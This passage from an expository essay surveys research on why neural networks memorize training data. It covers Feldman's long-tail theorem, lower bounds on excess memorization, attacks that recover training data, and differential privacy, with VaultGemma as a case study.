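Feldman and Zhang looked for these effects in real networks by training them on random subsets of CIFAR-100, ImageNet and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and estimating a memorization score for each training image. About 32% of ImageNet's training images scored 0.3 or more, and 36% of CIFAR-100's scored 0.25 or more. Memorization mattered much less on MNIST, which has little variety and many examples of each digit. The images with high scores were unusual, ambiguous or mislabelled, as the theory predicts.

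Removing the 32% of ImageNet images with the highest memorization scores and retraining lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with about 2.6 points for the same number of random images. The memorized images therefore contributed more to accuracy than average, even though some had wrong labels. But the difference is less than a point, and removing an image takes away everything the network might have learned from it, not only its label.

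A more specific test looked for pairs of one training image and one test image from the same class. A pair counted if the training image had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and training on it raised the chance of labelling the test image correctly by at least 15 percentage points.

| Collection | Pairs | Test images in the pairs | Share of the test set | Test images helped by only one training image |
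|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

Most of these test images depended on a single training image, as expected if those training images were singletons from rare subpopulations. Feldman and Zhang then retrained on CIFAR-100 without the paired training images, and test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. Most of the loss was on the 888 paired test images, which resembled the removed training images. Accuracy on them fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, accounting for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall.

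Some of that benefit comes from how people collected the images. CIFAR-100 contains many near-duplicates, and when a training image had an influence above 0.4 on a test image, the two were nearly always near-duplicates or from the same series of photographs. Memorization improves accuracy on copies of training images for a reason unrelated to rare subpopulations. However, more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and most of those pairs showed similar objects in pictures from different sets. The pairs are the best evidence that memorizing one example helps with others like it, though the measured effect on CIFAR-100 is probably too large.

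### Suppressing memorization during training

If memorization is necessary for accuracy, preventing it should lower accuracy. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues seemed to find otherwise in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017). They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with real labels and with random ones, using several regularizers at various strengths. The most effective, dropout, switches off random parts of the network during training. It greatly reduced the networks' ability to fit random labels but hardly affected their accuracy on new images with real labels. Networks trained on partly random labels also reached their best accuracy on new images before they fit the random labels, which suggests that networks learn patterns first and exceptions later.

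Feldman replies that the regularized networks were still memorizing. Almost all of them fitted the real training labels nearly perfectly, but their test accuracy was at most 78%. The average memorization score equals the generalization gap, so it was about 0.2 for these networks. Two of the regularizers stopped the networks from fitting the real labels completely, and with them, test accuracy fell along with the ability to fit random labels. I think this reply succeeds. Arpit and colleagues measured how well a network can fit an entirely random data set, and a network can lose much of that ability and still memorize the rare cases in real data.

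In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) suppressed memorization more directly. They gave each training image an extra random label and added a small output layer to predict it from the network's internal features. Because the labels are random, the layer can succeed only if the features identify individual images. On ImageNet, it predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly, although there were 100,000 possible labels. The researchers then penalized the network whenever the layer succeeded, until the layer did no better than chance.

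The penalty's effect on accuracy depended on the data. On the full ImageNet dataset, it raised test accuracy by 1.5 points to 68.5%. Even a weak penalty lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100, though by less on a version whose test set contained no copies of training images. When Becker and colleagues trained on subsets of ImageNet, the penalty helped only if the subset was large. On a version of ImageNet with deliberately uneven class sizes, the penalized network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images. The penalty improved accuracy substantially when wrong labels were added to the training data.

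This is roughly what Feldman's theory predicts, since memorization helped where examples were scarce and hurt where they were plentiful or many were mislabeled. However, the gain on ImageNet does not show that the network did better without memorizing, because the penalty applied only to the last of 12 layers, and layers 2 to 6 then memorized more. When Becker and colleagues penalized all 12 layers, test accuracy did not improve.

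Their measure also differs from Feldman's, and the two were almost uncorrelated across CIFAR-100 images (r = 0.08). A network may be able to tell one ordinary photograph of a bee from another even if it could label that photograph correctly without training on it. Becker and colleagues object that Feldman's score really measures how well a network can predict an image's label from the rest of the data. But the theorem depends on that quantity, because a singleton's label has to be memorized only when the network can't predict it from the rest of the data.

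### When other examples supply the label

The premise most open to challenge is that a learner can't predict a subpopulation's label before seeing an example from it, since a network that has seen many breeds of dog will probably recognize an unfamiliar breed as a dog. Cheng, Duchi and Kuditipudi (2022), in *Memorize to Generalize*, describe Feldman's result as resting on the assumption that the labels of different subpopulations are essentially independent.

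A learner that doesn't memorize loses less accuracy when general patterns predict more of the rare labels. In the Zipf example, suppose that general patterns let a learner label 80% of the singletons correctly without training on them. Without memorizing, it then gets only 20% of them wrong and loses about 1.6 points of accuracy instead of about 8. Feldman's bound accounts for this by counting only the uncertainty that remains after the learner has used everything else. He adds that the relevant uncertainty is the learner's own, so if a simple rule exists but no practical method can find it, the learner still has to memorize.

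Shared structure does not always remove the need to fit individual examples closely. Cheng and colleagues studied linear regression, in which a single rule covers all the data: each response is a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise of variance σ². They assumed more weights than examples, in a fixed ratio γ. The true rule would have a mean squared error of σ² on the training data, because it ignores the noise. But for small σ², the best predictor has a training error of only about

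σ⁴ / (σ² + 1 − 1/γ)

With σ² = 0.01 and twice as many weights as examples, this threshold is about 0.0002, or one-fiftieth of the noise variance. Once training error exceeds it, the extra error on new cases eventually grows in proportion to the training error. The most accurate predictor therefore has to fit most of the noise, even though no example belongs to a separate subpopulation. Here "memorization" means low training error, so the result supports Feldman's conclusion but is not an instance of his theorem.

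Memorizing can be even more valuable when examples are combinations of features. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, considered examples that each contain a few features, some common and some rare, where the response is the sum of the features' effects. If a training example contains one rare feature among common ones, a learner that knows the common features' effects can subtract them to find the rare feature's effect. It can then predict the response to combinations of rare features that never appeared together in training. Zhou and colleagues proved that when the training responses contain noise of variance σ², the expected squared error on a combination of t features, each seen exactly once, is at most about σ²t.

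They found a similar effect in neural networks trained to add three handwritten digits. They inserted images of handwritten characters from another collection, Omniglot, into the training data, with each character appearing exactly once. Networks that processed each image separately could handle new sums with two of these characters, provided they had memorized the training data. Networks kept from memorizing by a strong penalty on large parameters did significantly worse, as did networks that took in all three images as one. These tasks are small and artificial, but they show that a memorized example can be useful well outside its own subpopulation.

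### Telling rare cases from outliers

In Feldman's model, the learner knows only how often each subpopulation appeared. A real learner also sees the image, which may be blurred, corrupted or visibly unlike anything in its class. If these signs identified the 495 nearly worthless singletons in the worked example, the learner could skip them and lose half a point. In their survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue that existing work wrongly treats unusual but valid examples the same as noisy ones. They describe possible ways to tell the two apart, such as checking whether separately trained models disagree about an example or whether a tiny change to the image alters the answer.

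Unlabelled data could help too. If the learner in the worked example also had 100,000 unlabelled examples, each common subpopulation would appear in them about 100 times and each rare one about once. Counting similar cases would then distinguish the common subpopulations from the rare ones.

This objection weakens the claim that the best learner must memorize useless labels, but not the claim that it must memorize useful ones. The 184 singletons from the common subpopulations still contribute 18.4 points, and the learner still has to get each label from a single example.

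### Abstaining and looking up

The theorem assumes that the model answers every question and is scored only on whether each answer is right. A model that may say "I don't know" can avoid wrong answers on rare cases without memorizing them. Where a mistake can cause serious harm, as in a medical diagnosis, abstaining may be the better choice. But its accuracy is still lower than that of a learner that memorized the singletons, which answers those cases correctly. Memorization is therefore necessary for near-optimal average accuracy, but not for a developer who can accept a loss of several points.

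Another option is to keep the rare examples in a database that the model can search. The model's parameters then need not contain the labels, but deleting an example from the database would still make the answer fail. By Feldman's score, the system has therefore memorized the label, just as a nearest-neighbour classifier does. The practical difference is large, though, because an operator can delete a record or restrict who may see it, which is much harder to do with a network's parameters.

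### Harmless but unnecessary fitting

Several theoretical papers have shown that a model can fit all its training data, including some noise, and still be as accurate as possible in the limit of large data sets. These results explain why memorizing need not hurt accuracy, but they give no reason to memorize, because, as Feldman points out, some method that doesn't fit the data perfectly does at least as well in the problems they study. Feldman's theorem gives a reason, but only when the data have a tail of subpopulations with frequencies near 1/n.

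Even then, a perfect fit is not always best. In the regression problem of Cheng and colleagues, ridge regression is the most accurate method, slightly better than fitting the data exactly. It slightly penalizes large weights and so leaves a small training error. Feldman's version with noisy labels leads to the same conclusion, since the best learner memorizes singletons but does not fit a wrong label when other examples contradict it.

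### When memorizing gets in the way of learning

In Feldman's model, memorizing an example never stops the learner from finding a pattern, but in real training it may. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a network trained on photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand on grass and most of the camels on sand, so the network can label most images correctly from the background, which is easier to learn than the animal. Exceptions, such as a cow on sand, should then force it to learn what a cow looks like. But if each image has details of its own, the network can memorize the exceptions instead. This brings its training error to zero, which removes the pressure to learn what the animals look like.

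Bayat and colleagues studied a linear model trained on images with a background feature, an animal feature and random details. They proved that without the random details, the model relies on the animal and labels new images correctly, but that with enough of them and a background that is easy enough to learn, it labels new images by their background alone. If cows and camels in the test data are equally likely to stand on grass or sand, the model is right only half the time. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) uses the term "spurious memorization" for networks that fit exceptions to patterns like this in training by memorizing them.

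As a remedy, Bayat and colleagues give an example more weight in the training loss when networks that did not train on it misclassify it. On CelebA, a collection of face photographs, this raised accuracy on the group of images with the lowest accuracy from 47.2% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 95.6% to 92.4%. On Waterbirds, where the background is misleading for some birds, accuracy on the worst group rose from 72.6% to 88.1%, and the average fell from 97.3% to 90.4%. In both cases, they used group labels in separate validation data to choose the models.

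The drop in average accuracy fits Feldman's theorem, which concerns averages and assumes that test data come from the same source as the training data. The cow example is a more serious problem for the theory. If 90% of the training animals stand on their usual background, a network that relies on the background is right on about 90% of new images from the same source, while one that learned the animals would be right on nearly all. Memorizing the exceptions therefore lowers average accuracy too. The theorem does not rule this out, because it compares each learner with an ideal one that memorizes rare labels and makes the best use of every pattern. It shows that the best learner memorizes, but a given network may still improve if it memorizes less.

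### Labels and text

The theorem concerns memorizing labels and does not show that a model must store its training examples in full. With ten classes, each label carries at most 3.3 bits, so the labels of the 679 singletons in the worked example require at most about 2,300 bits. The learner also needs some information about each example to recognize other members of its subpopulation, but a few distinguishing features may be enough.

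The same distinction applies to a language model if we treat the next piece of text as the label. To answer when *The Shining* came out, a model needs to store the year but not the training sentence that contained it. The accuracy lost by omitting a rare fact also depends on how often users ask about it. They practically never ask for a private person's phone number, so leaving it out would barely reduce accuracy. If the model can't distinguish such numbers from rare facts that people do ask about, the argument about singletons still applies. But a developer can often recognize a phone number by its format and remove it before training.

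The theorem also does not account for the copying of famous books such as the first Harry Potter novel, because text that appears on many websites is not a singleton. Feldman acknowledges that neural networks memorize much more than labels. He later worked with Brown and others on the separate question of whether accuracy can ever require a model to keep details of its examples that are irrelevant to the task.

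## When irrelevant details must be memorized too

A learner sometimes has to store details irrelevant to its task because it can't tell which details are irrelevant. In the record example, a learner with a single record can't distinguish the 100 pattern bits from the 40 coin flips. If it discards 40 positions at random, it loses about 29 pattern bits and 11 coin flips.

In this small case, the loss does no harm if the task is to recognize other records with the same pattern among random strings. Thirty stored positions are enough, because a record with the pattern agrees with about 26 of them and a random string with about 15. Discarding positions does harm when the pattern is a small part of a long record, because the learner then needs the weak evidence from every position.

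### Labelling clusters from one example

Brown and colleagues built a task of this kind. Each cluster is a subpopulation with its own label and fixed bits at a small random set of positions. Examples from the cluster share those bits, and the rest are chosen independently by fair coin flips. The learner trains on labelled examples and then has to name the cluster of a new one.

In the experiments, examples have 1,000 bits, and each cluster fixes about 170 of them. Two examples from the same cluster agree at about 585 positions, the fixed ones plus half of the rest. Two examples from different clusters agree at about 500, with a standard deviation of 16. A learner that stores one whole example per cluster can therefore label new examples almost perfectly by finding the closest match. If it stores only 250 random positions of each example, the right cluster leads by about 21 matches instead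 of 85, and the standard deviation of the number of matches is 8. Of the roughly 300 other clusters in the training data, about one would match equally well by luck.

A learner that knew which positions were fixed could store far less. It would need only 20 of them, since an example from another cluster matches all 20 only about once in a million times. Storing 20 positions and their values takes about 220 bits, and would take only about 420 if the examples were a million bits long. But a learner with a single example can't tell which positions are fixed.

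Brown and colleagues proved that no learner can avoid this cost. Their simplest case has n equally common clusters and n training examples of d bits each, so about 37% of the examples are singletons. Each cluster fixes just enough positions for one example to be useful. Any learner whose error is within a small constant of the best possible then satisfies

I(model; data | source) = Ω(nd)

The left-hand side is excess memorization. Ω(nd) means at least some fixed fraction of nd, the total number of bits in the data, however large n and d become. An observer who knows the source knows every cluster's fixed positions and values, so the bits counted here are almost all coin flips. The result holds for every training method and kind of model, and it implies that the model must take up at least that much space.

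The bound depends on the learner not knowing the source, since a learner that knew the clusters in advance would need no excess memorization. In the proof, the learner knows the distribution the clusters are drawn from but not which clusters were drawn. If the clusters also differ in frequency, the learner may have to store the coin flips even of singletons from clusters that will almost never recur, for the same reason that it must memorize useless labels in the long-tail theorem.

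### Storing whole examples

For cluster labelling, the proof method can guarantee memorization of at most about 72% of the singletons' bits. Brown and colleagues conjecture that the true figure is nearly 100%, and they proved the equivalent for another task, a simple model of text prediction. In this task, each subpopulation has a random reference string of d bits. A training example consists of the subpopulation's number, a random-length prefix of the string, and the next bit as the label. Noise flips each bit with a small probability. The learner then sees a new prefix from the same subpopulation and must predict the next bit.

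The new stretch can end anywhere, so any bit of the training example might be the answer, and the learner can't tell which bits the noise has flipped. As its error approaches the best possible, its excess memorization approaches all the information about the singletons that an observer who knows the source would still lack. With strings of 1,000 bits and noise that flips one bit in ten, a singleton has about 500 bits on average, and the flips add about 0.47 bits of uncertainty at each position. A near-optimal learner therefore memorizes about 235 excess bits per singleton. Given the model and the reference string, the observer could find nearly every place where noise had altered the training example, as if a language model had stored a document's typing errors along with its sentences.

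Near-optimal learners still make many errors here. Even the best learner gets about a third of new cases from these subpopulations wrong, because the training stretch is often too short to contain the answer.

### From stored bits to recovered data

These theorems concern the information a model contains, which an attacker may be unable to extract. Brown and colleagues tested recovery on the 1,000-bit cluster task with 500 examples. They trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, and a neural network with one hidden layer of 1,500 units. Both labelled all their training examples correctly and mislabelled only 3% and 6% of new examples from singleton clusters.

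The attacker knew the label of a singleton and could get the classifier's probability for that label on any input. One attack starts from a random string and goes through it position by position, keeping whichever value makes the label more probable. The other tries both values at each position in many random strings and takes a majority vote. With the better attack for each classifier, the attacker recovered every bit of the singletons from the logistic regression and 97.7% of the bits from the network. Guessing would recover half. After about 750 training steps, an attack already recovered almost 90% of the singletons' bits from the network, even though it still mislabelled almost all new examples from the singleton clusters.

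This is strong evidence of recovery for one artificial task and small classifiers, but other work shows how much recovery depends on what the attacker knows. Different data can produce the same model. For example, the points (1, 1) and (2, 2) give the same fitted line as (3, 3) and (4, 4), so nobody can tell from the line which points produced it. *On Reconstructing Training Data From Bayesian Posteriors and Trained Models* (2025) uses a similarly simple model to argue that a reconstruction may fail because of the model, not because the attack is weak. *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025) proves that for certain neural networks, infinitely many alternative training sets are consistent with the trained network, some of them arbitrarily far from the true one. In its experiments on synthetic data and CIFAR images, reconstruction got worse as the attacker knew less about the range of values the data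 could take.

This does not contradict the lower bounds. Excess memorization assumes an observer who knows the source completely and can therefore rule out most alternative data sets as implausible. *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* (2026) gives the attacker similar knowledge and gets the opposite result. The attacker has a test for whether an example was in the training data, and in principle can run it on every possible example and keep those that pass. If the test produces few enough false positives, the list contains only training examples. The paper proves that in stochastic convex optimization, where the loss is bowl-shaped in the parameters, an efficient attack can recover a constant fraction of the training examples from any learner with low error on all sources. But the attacker gets to design the source, and the loss of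 a deep network is not bowl-shaped.

Recognizing a training example is much easier than rebuilding one. *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) measures only recognition. The examples come in pairs, and a coin flip decides which one of each pair the learner trains on. The paper counts how many bits the model reveals about the flips, which is at most one per pair, and proves that a learner within ε of the lowest possible error must reveal on the order of 1/ε² bits. Halving ε therefore roughly quadruples the minimum. For some stochastic convex optimization problems, the paper also constructs an attacker that picks out a significant fraction of the training examples.

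The difference also appeared when Morris and colleagues trained small language models on deduplicated web text and ran both a membership test and the prefix test. In some cases, the membership test scored 0.97, where 0.5 is chance, while the prefix test extracted nothing. A model can hold enough information about a passage for a test to detect that the passage was in its training data, but not enough to recite it.

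### Why weak resemblance is expensive

The proof for cluster labelling relies on a general fact about information. A model's only link to a new example runs through its training data, so it can't hold more information about the new example than about the data. This is the data processing inequality. If the training data resemble the new example only weakly, most of what the model holds about them is useless for the new one. A strong data processing inequality puts a number on the loss:

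I(model; new example) ≤ ρ × I(model; training data), with ρ below 1

A correct answer requires a certain amount of information about the new example, and the model must hold at least 1/ρ times that amount of information about the training data.

In the 1,000-bit task, two examples from the same cluster have a correlation of 0.17 at each position. For random bits, ρ is the square of the correlation, about 0.029, so each useful bit requires at least 35 stored bits. Picking the right cluster among the roughly 184 singletons takes about 7.5 useful bits, so a nearly perfect learner must store about 260 bits per singleton. Up to about 180 of these can be information about the source, so at least 80 are excess. The classifiers in the experiment evidently stored far more than this minimum, since the attacks recovered nearly all 1,000 bits.

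### How more examples reduce the cost

Brown and colleagues' bound applies only to singletons. Feldman and colleagues used strong data processing inequalities to study the case of several examples per cluster. Their learner is given n examples of one cluster and must decide whether a new point belongs to that cluster or to the background.

In the Gaussian version, a cluster has a random centre, which is a list of d numbers. Each example is the centre multiplied by a small number λ, plus random noise. For a learner with error rate α, they prove

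excess memorization ≥ (1 − λ²) / (λ⁴n) × (1 − 2α) log₂((1 − α)/α)

They set λ in proportion to 1/d^¼, which is roughly the weakest signal at which one example suffices. The lower bound on excess bits is then of order d/n, where n is the number of examples. With d = 10,000, λ = 0.2 and an error rate of 5%, a learner must hold at least about 2,300 excess bits with one example, 230 with ten and 23 with a hundred.

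A simple method comes close to this bound by averaging the n examples, which cancels part of the noise, and keeping only about d/n of the d coordinates. With ten examples and d = 10,000, 1,000 averaged coordinates separate the cluster from the background almost as well as all 10,000 coordinates of a single example. Feldman and colleagues proved that the method works up to about √d examples, and they don't know of a matching method beyond that. If the coordinates are bits instead of real numbers, about √d log d examples are enough to recover the centre by majority vote, after which a learner needs almost no excess memorization.

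In the cluster task that Brown and colleagues call the sparse Boolean problem, the amount the learner must memorize falls much faster, in proportion to d/2²ⁿ. As in the record example, each new example lets the learner discard about half of the remaining coin-flip positions, so the fixed positions make up about twice as large a share of what is left. The number of positions the learner needs is inversely proportional to the square of that share, so it falls to about a quarter. With five examples, the learner must memorize 1/256 as much as with one, compared with a fifth as much in the Gaussian problem. This holds while n is small compared with the logarithm of d.

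So a learner needs to memorize less when it has more examples of a cluster, but how much less depends on how the useful signal is spread through them. The examples also have to be distinct, because a second copy of the same record doesn't help the learner tell which bits are random. Repetition also makes a real model more likely to store the text. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) found that the open Pythia models memorized both duplicated and rare sequences. The duplicated sequences needed many copies because training on other text partly erased them.

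Collecting more data does not always put more examples in each cluster, since a long tail keeps supplying new clusters. Even without a tail, the total amount of memorization can stay large. Feldman and colleagues proved that the memorization required for separate clusters adds up, with each cluster's share depending on its number of examples. Suppose there are k equally common clusters and about k log k examples. Hardly any singletons remain, so the bound of Brown and colleagues no longer implies any memorization, but each cluster still requires memorizing about d/log k bits in the Gaussian problem. Feldman and colleagues describe the total as nearly proportional to the size of the data, ignoring logarithmic factors. Those factors matter in practice, since with a million clusters the total is only about 1/190 of the bits in the data.

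### The step to language models

Feldman and colleagues argue that language models face many small problems of this kind. A language model represents each context as a list of numbers, with similar contexts close together. Nearby contexts usually have the same next token, so text looks like a mixture of clusters, many of them rare. To predict well in a rare cluster, the model has to judge from a few examples whether a new context belongs to it. Feldman and colleagues model the clusters as Gaussian because such distributions are common in nature, but they acknowledge that real clusters depend on the model's representation and may not have a simple form.

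The strongest version of the conclusion can't be true of today's models, which, like GPT-2, have far too little capacity to store most of their training text. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, which can store only about 0.002 bits per token. If all text behaved like the cluster tasks, a model of this size could not be near-optimal, so either the argument covers only a small part of the text or current models are well short of the best possible accuracy. Morris and colleagues also found that, as they added training text, the share of training passages a model could complete fell to the share for passages it had never seen. The theory predicts this for well-covered material, but an average over passages is weak evidence about the rarest ones.

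What "near-optimal" means for real text is also unclear. The theorems compare a learner with the best one, averaged over sources drawn from a known range. This implies that every near-optimal learner memorizes a lot on at least one source, but that source may not be English. Brown and colleagues also match the number of clusters to the number of examples, and for a fixed source the guarantee weakens as the amount of data grows.

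The signal in a rare context may also be much stronger than in these tasks. The signal in the Gaussian problem is so faint that the learner needs evidence from thousands of coordinates. Raising λ from 0.2 to 0.5 lowers the minimum for one example from 2,300 bits to about 46, regardless of the number of coordinates. A context that names an obscure novel probably has a strong signal, because the title alone identifies the cluster.

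The most important assumption is that clusters are independent, so that nothing learned from one helps with another. Brown and colleagues call this a significant simplification for language and images, though they expect weaker versions of their results to hold without it. In the 1,000-bit task, about 130 of the 500 clusters appear at least twice in the training data. If all clusters fixed the same 170 positions, each with its own values, the examples within each of those 130 clusters would agree at those positions. The chance that a coin-flip position would also agree within every one of them is less than 1 in 2¹³⁰. The learner could therefore identify the fixed positions and store only those for each singleton, with no need to store the coin flips.

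Real text has a lot of shared structure of this kind. A model that has read millions of documents has ample evidence that typing errors and page numbers rarely affect what comes next, so it can ignore one in a document it sees only once. This structure helps less with an unusual web address or serial number. Some readers will need the exact characters but most never will, and a single document may not show whether the characters will be needed.

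## Differential privacy as a limit on memorization

A developer who can't tell which details of a document will matter can instead limit how much any one document affects the model. Differential privacy (DP) guarantees such a limit. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006 for analyzing private data, and researchers later adapted it to training neural networks.

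### The definition

A training method A satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one unit of data and any set S of possible outcomes,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Differential privacy limits how much adding one unit of training data can change the probability of any training outcome. The unit can be a stretch of text, a document or everything one person wrote. If ε is 0.1 and δ is negligible, adding one unit can make an outcome at most 1.11 times as probable. If ε is 2, the limit is 7.4 times.

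The other number, δ, has to be tiny. A method that simply published each training record with probability δ would satisfy the definition with ε = 0, and would expose nδ of n records on average. Developers therefore usually set δ to about 1/n or less.

The label memorization score measures how much one example affects one prediction, whereas DP limits the effect of every possible unit on anything anyone could compute from the model. DP is a property of the training method, so nobody can check it by looking at a finished model. A model trained without DP hasn't necessarily memorized anything.

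### Clipping, noise and accounting

Neural networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent. Each step draws a batch of examples and computes the batch's gradient, a list of numbers showing how the loss changes with each parameter. It then moves the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, the 2016 paper that set out DP-SGD, changed this procedure in two ways.

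DP-SGD computes a separate gradient for each example and clips it, shrinking it to length C if it is longer than that. It then sums the clipped gradients and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ × C to every coordinate. One example can shift the sum by at most C, and the noise makes a shift of that size hard to detect.

Each step still reveals a little, and training takes thousands of steps. Privacy accounting calculates the total ε from the noise level σ, the number of steps and the chance that a given example is in a batch. Random batches reduce the privacy loss because a step reveals nothing about examples outside its batch. Better accounting can lower the stated ε without any change to the training. For one setting with 400 passes through the data, *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* reports an ε of 24.22 under an older method of accounting and 2.55 under its own. A stated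 ε is therefore an upper limit on the privacy loss, and the true loss may be smaller.

### A label and a secret

DP puts a limit on the label memorization score, p − q, where p and q are the chances of a correct label with and without the example. The definition applies both to getting the label right and to getting it wrong:

p ≤ e^ε × q + δ  and  1 − q ≤ e^ε × (1 − p) + δ

Adding the two inequalities and solving for p − q gives

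p − q ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1)

*Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies* (Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues, 2020) proves this bound for attacks that guess whether an example was in the training data. The same proof works for the memorization score. When δ is negligible, the score is at most 0.05 at ε = 0.1, 0.46 at ε = 1 and 0.76 at ε = 2. Keeping every score below Feldman's threshold of 0.5 requires ε to be at most about 1.1. The average score equals the generalization gap, so the same formula caps the expected gap at 5 percentage points for ε = 0.1 and 76 for ε = 2.

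The limit of 0.76 can't be lowered without knowing more about the training method, because randomized response reaches it. In this old survey technique, people answer a yes-or-no question truthfully with a fixed probability and otherwise give the opposite answer. With ε = 2, they can tell the truth 88% of the time and give the opposite answer 12% of the time, a difference of 0.76.

A secret with many possible values is much better protected, because a model that never saw it has almost no chance of guessing it. The first inequality, p ≤ e^ε × q + δ, then sets the limit. *That which we call private* (2019) uses the same inequality to limit how often an attacker can correctly identify a training example. The table applies both inequalities at ε = 2 and δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, and assumes that the information appears in only one unit of training data.

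| What the model would have to store | Chance of guessing it | Highest chance after training on it |
|---|---|---|
| One of two labels | 50% | 93% |
| One of ten labels | 10% | 74% |
| One of 1,000 labels | 0.1% | 0.74% |
| A phone number of seven random digits | 1 in 10 million | 7.4 in 10 million |
| A secret of 40 random bits | 1 in 1.1 trillion | 1 in 8.6 billion |

The same guarantee therefore allows a model to memorize a label but practically rules out memorizing a long random string. Apart from δ, including one unit in the training data can raise the log-probability of any outcome by at most ε / ln 2 bits, which is 2.9 bits at ε = 2. That is most of the 3.3 bits needed to pick one of ten labels, but only a small fraction of the 40 bits needed to specify a 40-bit secret. Nearly all of the remaining chance of memorizing the secret comes from δ.

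These limits hold for any attack that ends in a single guess, even if the attacker can read every parameter. An attacker who can check a million guesses starts with a million times the chance of being right, so the limit for the 40-bit secret rises to about 1 in 150,000.

### Repeated text

The guarantee weakens quickly when the same secret appears in several units. Let p_k be the chance that a model outputs the secret after training on k copies. A dataset with k copies differs by one unit from a dataset with k − 1, so p_k ≤ e^ε × p_(k−1) + δ. Applying this k times gives

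p_k ≤ e^(kε) × p_0 + δ × (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

This is the group rule that Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit!*, use to turn protection for single records into protection for people who contributed up to k of them. (Their printed formula has e^(kε−1) in place of e^(kε) − 1, which can't be right, because with one copy it does not give back δ.) For the 40-bit secret, with the same ε and δ as before, the rule gives these limits:

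| Copies in separate units | Highest chance that the model outputs the secret |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 8.6 billion |
| 5 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 7 | 1 in 46,000 |
| 10 | 0.9% |
| 11 | 6.5% |
| 12 | 48% |
| 13 | no limit |

Each extra copy multiplies the limit by at least 7.4. At 13 copies the limit is above 1, so the guarantee no longer rules out the model printing the secret, though the model won't necessarily do so.

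The result also depends on which version of the rule one uses. Ganesh (2024), in *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling*, quotes a simpler and looser version that gives 53% at ten copies and no limit at eleven. Both versions hold for any DP method, so they don't account for the fact that in DP-SGD the copies rarely land in the same batch. Ganesh shows how to calculate the exact guarantee for a group from the random number of copies in each batch. This better accounting slows the loss of protection but can't stop it, since in his comparison the ε for k copies is never less than k times the ε for one.

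### VaultGemma

Google trained VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model released in September 2025, with differential privacy from the start. According to its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), the model learned from the same 13 trillion tokens of web pages, code and scientific articles as Google's earlier Gemma 2 27B. Its privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 English words.

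A sequence can be part of a document or contain several documents, because Google split long documents and packed short ones together. Google also sampled some documents more than once, up to seven times, and repeated sequences count as separate units under the guarantee. A 40-bit secret on a single web page could therefore be in seven units, for which the group rule gives a limit of 1 in 46,000.

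The VaultGemma team ran the prefix test on about a million samples from the training data, with prefixes and suffixes of 50 tokens. The model reproduced no suffix, either exactly or within an edit distance of 10%. Every earlier Gemma model showed detectable memorization on this test. With no copies in a million samples, the true rate is probably below about 3 in a million. But the samples were spread evenly across the sources, so the test probably included few of the passages that appear hundreds of times, and the guarantee does not protect those passages.

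The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a model of the same size trained without differential privacy, and with the largest version of GPT-2, from 2019. ARC-Easy consists of school science questions, HellaSwag requires choosing the sentence that best continues a description, SocialIQA tests reasoning about social situations, and TriviaQA tests factual knowledge.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
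|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| HellaSwag | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| SocialIQA | 46.16 | 49.28 | not reported |
| TriviaQA | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

VaultGemma lost most on TriviaQA, where its score is less than a third of Gemma 3's. This is what one would expect if DP mainly stops a model from learning facts that few sequences mention. The comparison isn't clean, however, because Gemma 3 also has a newer design and training recipe. (A model that lacks a fact may also make one up, a problem that *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) takes up.)

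Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, that the privacy guarantee essentially keeps the model from learning a fact that appears in only one training sequence, though it can generally supply a fact that appears in many.

No larger language model trained from scratch with DP seems to have appeared since VaultGemma. In a June 2026 talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026) still used VaultGemma as the proof that DP works at production scale. The talk was mainly about fine-tuning existing models on a company's private data.

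### What compute, data and batch size can buy

DP makes models worse mostly because of the noise it adds during training, and larger batches reduce that noise. Averaging over a batch of B examples divides the noise by B, while the useful part of the gradient stays about the same size. VaultGemma used batches of about 518,000 sequences with σ = 0.614, so the noise on each parameter was about a millionth of the clipping limit C. Over a billion parameters, the noise vector had a length of about 0.04 C. With the same σ and batches of 1,024, it would have been about 19 C long, far longer than any example's clipped gradient. The length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of parameters, which is one reason large models are harder to train with DP.

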